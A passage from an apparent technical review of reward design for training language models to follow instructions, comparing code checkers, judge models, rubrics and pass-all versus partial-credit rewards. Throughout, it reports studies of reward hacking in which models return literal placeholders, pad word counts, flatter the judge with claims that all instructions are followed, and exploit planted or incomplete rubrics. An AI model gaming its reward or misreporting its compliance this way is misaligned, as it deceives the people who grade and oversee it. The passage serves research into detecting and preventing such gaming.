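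Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus to responses that a 30-billion-parameter judge rated above average. On the two models they tested, quality was 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than with CALIF, and constraint satisfaction was 2 to 3 points lower. The judge used the same prompt as the quality test, which gave this method an advantage on quality. CALIF's main practical benefit is that it needs no judge during training.

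### Why VerIF found no such loss

*VerIF* also trained models on constraints but found that their general ability held up. Its reward averages two pass-all scores, one from code for the code-checkable constraints and one from the judge model QwQ-32B for the judgment constraints, so each response gets 0, 0.5 or 1. An early version of Tülu 3 rose from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 fell slightly on AlpacaEval, from 16.6 to 15.5.

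The starting points explain part of the contrast with Pyatkin and colleagues. Their Tülu model had already gone through training on pairs of better and worse answers and had an AlpacaEval score of 33.5 to lose. *VerIF* used a version from before that training. The two models finished almost level, at 21.3 and 22.0, although the papers' AlpacaEval scores aren't strictly comparable. (The finished Tülu 3 gets 34.5 in one and 39.9 in the other.)

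The constraints also differ. For its training set, *VerIF* used a language model to write constraints that existing good responses already met, so every request had at least one good answer that satisfied nearly all of them. Pyatkin and colleagues attached randomly chosen constraints to requests, which is why "interview" appeared in a question about flower prices.

The third difference is the judge. About 78% of *VerIF*'s constraints are judgment constraints, many of them about content, and an empty reply would fail most of those. *VerIF* tests the judge's contribution by removing one grader at a time. All three benchmark scores in this table are percentages.

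| Graders used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge, for judgment constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code, for code-checkable constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Training only on scores from code checkers raised the model's score on IFEval, which is graded by code. But it lowered the score on CFBench, where a judge also grades meaning, below the starting model's. This result fits what Yoon and colleagues found, but the paper reporting it doesn't give AlpacaEval scores for these variants, so it doesn't show that the judge is what protected general ability.

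*IFDECORATOR* suggests that how well a judge protects against gaming depends on what the judge has to decide. Its reward is pass-all over code checks, judged criteria and a further check called IntentCheck, in which a judge works out what the user wanted and decides whether the response provides it. If it doesn't, the reward is 0. To measure gaming, the researchers used trap instructions that played no part in the reward. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and a model games it by returning the literal placeholder "<<title>>". Other traps catch dummy list entries, copied section markers and strings such as "p p p" that pad out a word count.

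With code checks alone, gaming peaked at 65.7% of the trap instructions. Adding judged criteria on matters such as style and coherence lowered the rate only slightly. According to the paper, IntentCheck reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. A judge that grades tone can still pass an empty answer in the right tone, so the rubric for a training prompt needs at least one criterion for whether the answer does what the prompt asks.

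### Gaming the judge

He et al., who built AdvancedIF, also used rubrics to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with a method they call RIFL. A fine-tuned model writes the rubric for each training prompt, a judge marks every criterion, and the reward is 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. The share of AdvancedIF prompts on which the model met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%.

In early experiments, the model learned to flatter the judge. It added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. Asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, one version followed the jokes with notes on which requirements they met, then revised one and printed the whole set again and again. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric:

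- The response is clean, without odd additions such as long self-evaluations.
- The response is complete, so its last sentence isn't cut off.

He and colleagues also trained the judge, first on human experts' verdicts and explanations, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its F1 score for agreement with experts rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. They report that these steps solved the problem, but give only examples, not counts. Both benchmarks on which RIFL made a clear difference used o3-mini as the grader. The score on IFEval, which uses code, hardly moved (89.9% to 90.0%), but IFEval had little room left for improvement, so this isn't strong evidence against RIFL.

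Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how such gaming affects performance by planting a known weakness in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on *VerIF*'s data. The reward was a judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a certain feature, such as self-praise. The model scored 31.7 on IFBench before training and 33.3 after training without the bonus. It scored 23.7 after training with a bonus for self-praise, and 27.3 with a bonus for certain words or a certain layout.

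Gaming began at about step 116 for the favoured words and step 478 for self-praise. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good responses, probably because training reinforced the two together. A bonus for phrases of blessing had no effect on this dataset, perhaps because the model hardly ever produced such phrases. A short trial run can therefore look clean even though the reward has a flaw that the model will later learn to exploit. The planted bonus was large, so weaknesses in real judges may do less damage.

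Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the mistakes that judges make naturally. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met were ones that three leading models all judged unmet.

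| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | from 39% to 65% during training | from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the apparent progress with the weak judge was false. Training steers the model towards responses that the judge gets wrong, so false-pass rates measured before training are unreliable afterwards. About a third of the false credits were for criteria that required two things when the response had only one, which is another reason to split such criteria before using them as a reward.

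The reward from the weak judge kept rising after real progress had stopped, so it could not be used to decide when to end training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal in the model's own probabilities. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses become without the rubric. This gap closes as the model learns to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing them. Within each run, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the three leading models' scores.

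### Gaming an incomplete rubric

A better judge doesn't help with requirements that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three leading models to compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The models preferred the answers from after training on 85.8% of the prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

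A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was on criteria that require accuracy or forbid something. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these figures are correlations. The natural test would be to train again with more weight on criteria that penalize errors and padding.

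Code checkers often made models write too little, while these rubrics made them write too much. In both cases, the reward did not penalize the change. A rubric for the letter to Ms Okafor that only listed facts to include would reward adding more of them and would not penalize the sentence about gas bills, a problem the fifth constraint prevents.

### Pass-all or fraction-passed as the reward

A pass-all reward is useless for training if no response passes every constraint. Suppose a model meets each of ten constraints half the time, independently. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses then contain one that passes everything. In the other groups, every reward is 0, so no response scores above the group average and GRPO gets no training signal. Fraction-passed rewards would still differ within almost every group. Once the model meets each constraint 90% of the time, about 97% of groups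 contain both a response that passes everything and one that doesn't, so the pass-all reward provides a signal in nearly every group.

Fraction-passed rewards have a different weakness, which *Replay Failures as Successes* calls ambiguity. Responses that break different constraints can earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show the model which constraint it broke. A model can also earn steady credit for the easy constraints and never learn the hard one.

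Experiments have given mixed results on whether pass-all or fraction-passed rewards work better. In RIFL, He and colleagues got an average of 58.1% on AdvancedIF with pass-all and 53.6% with fraction-passed, against 51.4% before training. An equal mix of the two gave 55.7%. *Replay Failures as Successes* trained three smaller models both ways on the same data and tested them on seven benchmarks. The fraction-passed reward did better in 17 of the 21 comparisons and averaged 0.7 points higher across all 21, even though the benchmarks used pass-all scoring. *Light-IF* (2025) reports a clearer difference for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which improved quickly and smoothly with partial credit but slowly and erratically without it.

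The starting model's strength probably explains some of this. Llama 4 Maverick already met every criterion on half of the AdvancedIF prompts, so a pass-all reward gave it plenty of successes to learn from. He and colleagues suggest that the fraction-passed reward is also noisier because the judge errs on individual criteria. This explanation is less convincing, since those errors affect pass-all too. In the earlier worked example, wrong verdicts cost 26% of perfect ten-constraint responses their full marks under pass-all, whereas a single wrong verdict would change a fraction-passed reward by only a tenth.

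Several methods are designed to combine the clear target of pass-all with the richer signal of partial credit. *Replay Failures as Successes* keeps the pass-all reward but reuses some failed responses. It deletes the constraints a response broke, then trains on the response and the edited instruction as a success. This beat both the ordinary pass-all and partial-credit rewards in all 21 comparisons. The method is risky when a deleted constraint is something people expect even if they don't state it. For example, the letter with the claim about gas bills would be treated as a successful response to a request that no longer forbids invented facts.

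*ScopeIF* (2026) instead gives partial credit for a failed constraint, so a letter just over the word limit earns more than one far over it. Averaging this credit could let several near misses outweigh a constraint that is fully met. To prevent this, the formula gives a response that meets *m* of *n* constraints a score of at least *m*/*n* but less than (*m* + 1)/*n*. If both letters met the other four of five constraints, each would score at least 0.8 but less than 1, below a letter that met all five.
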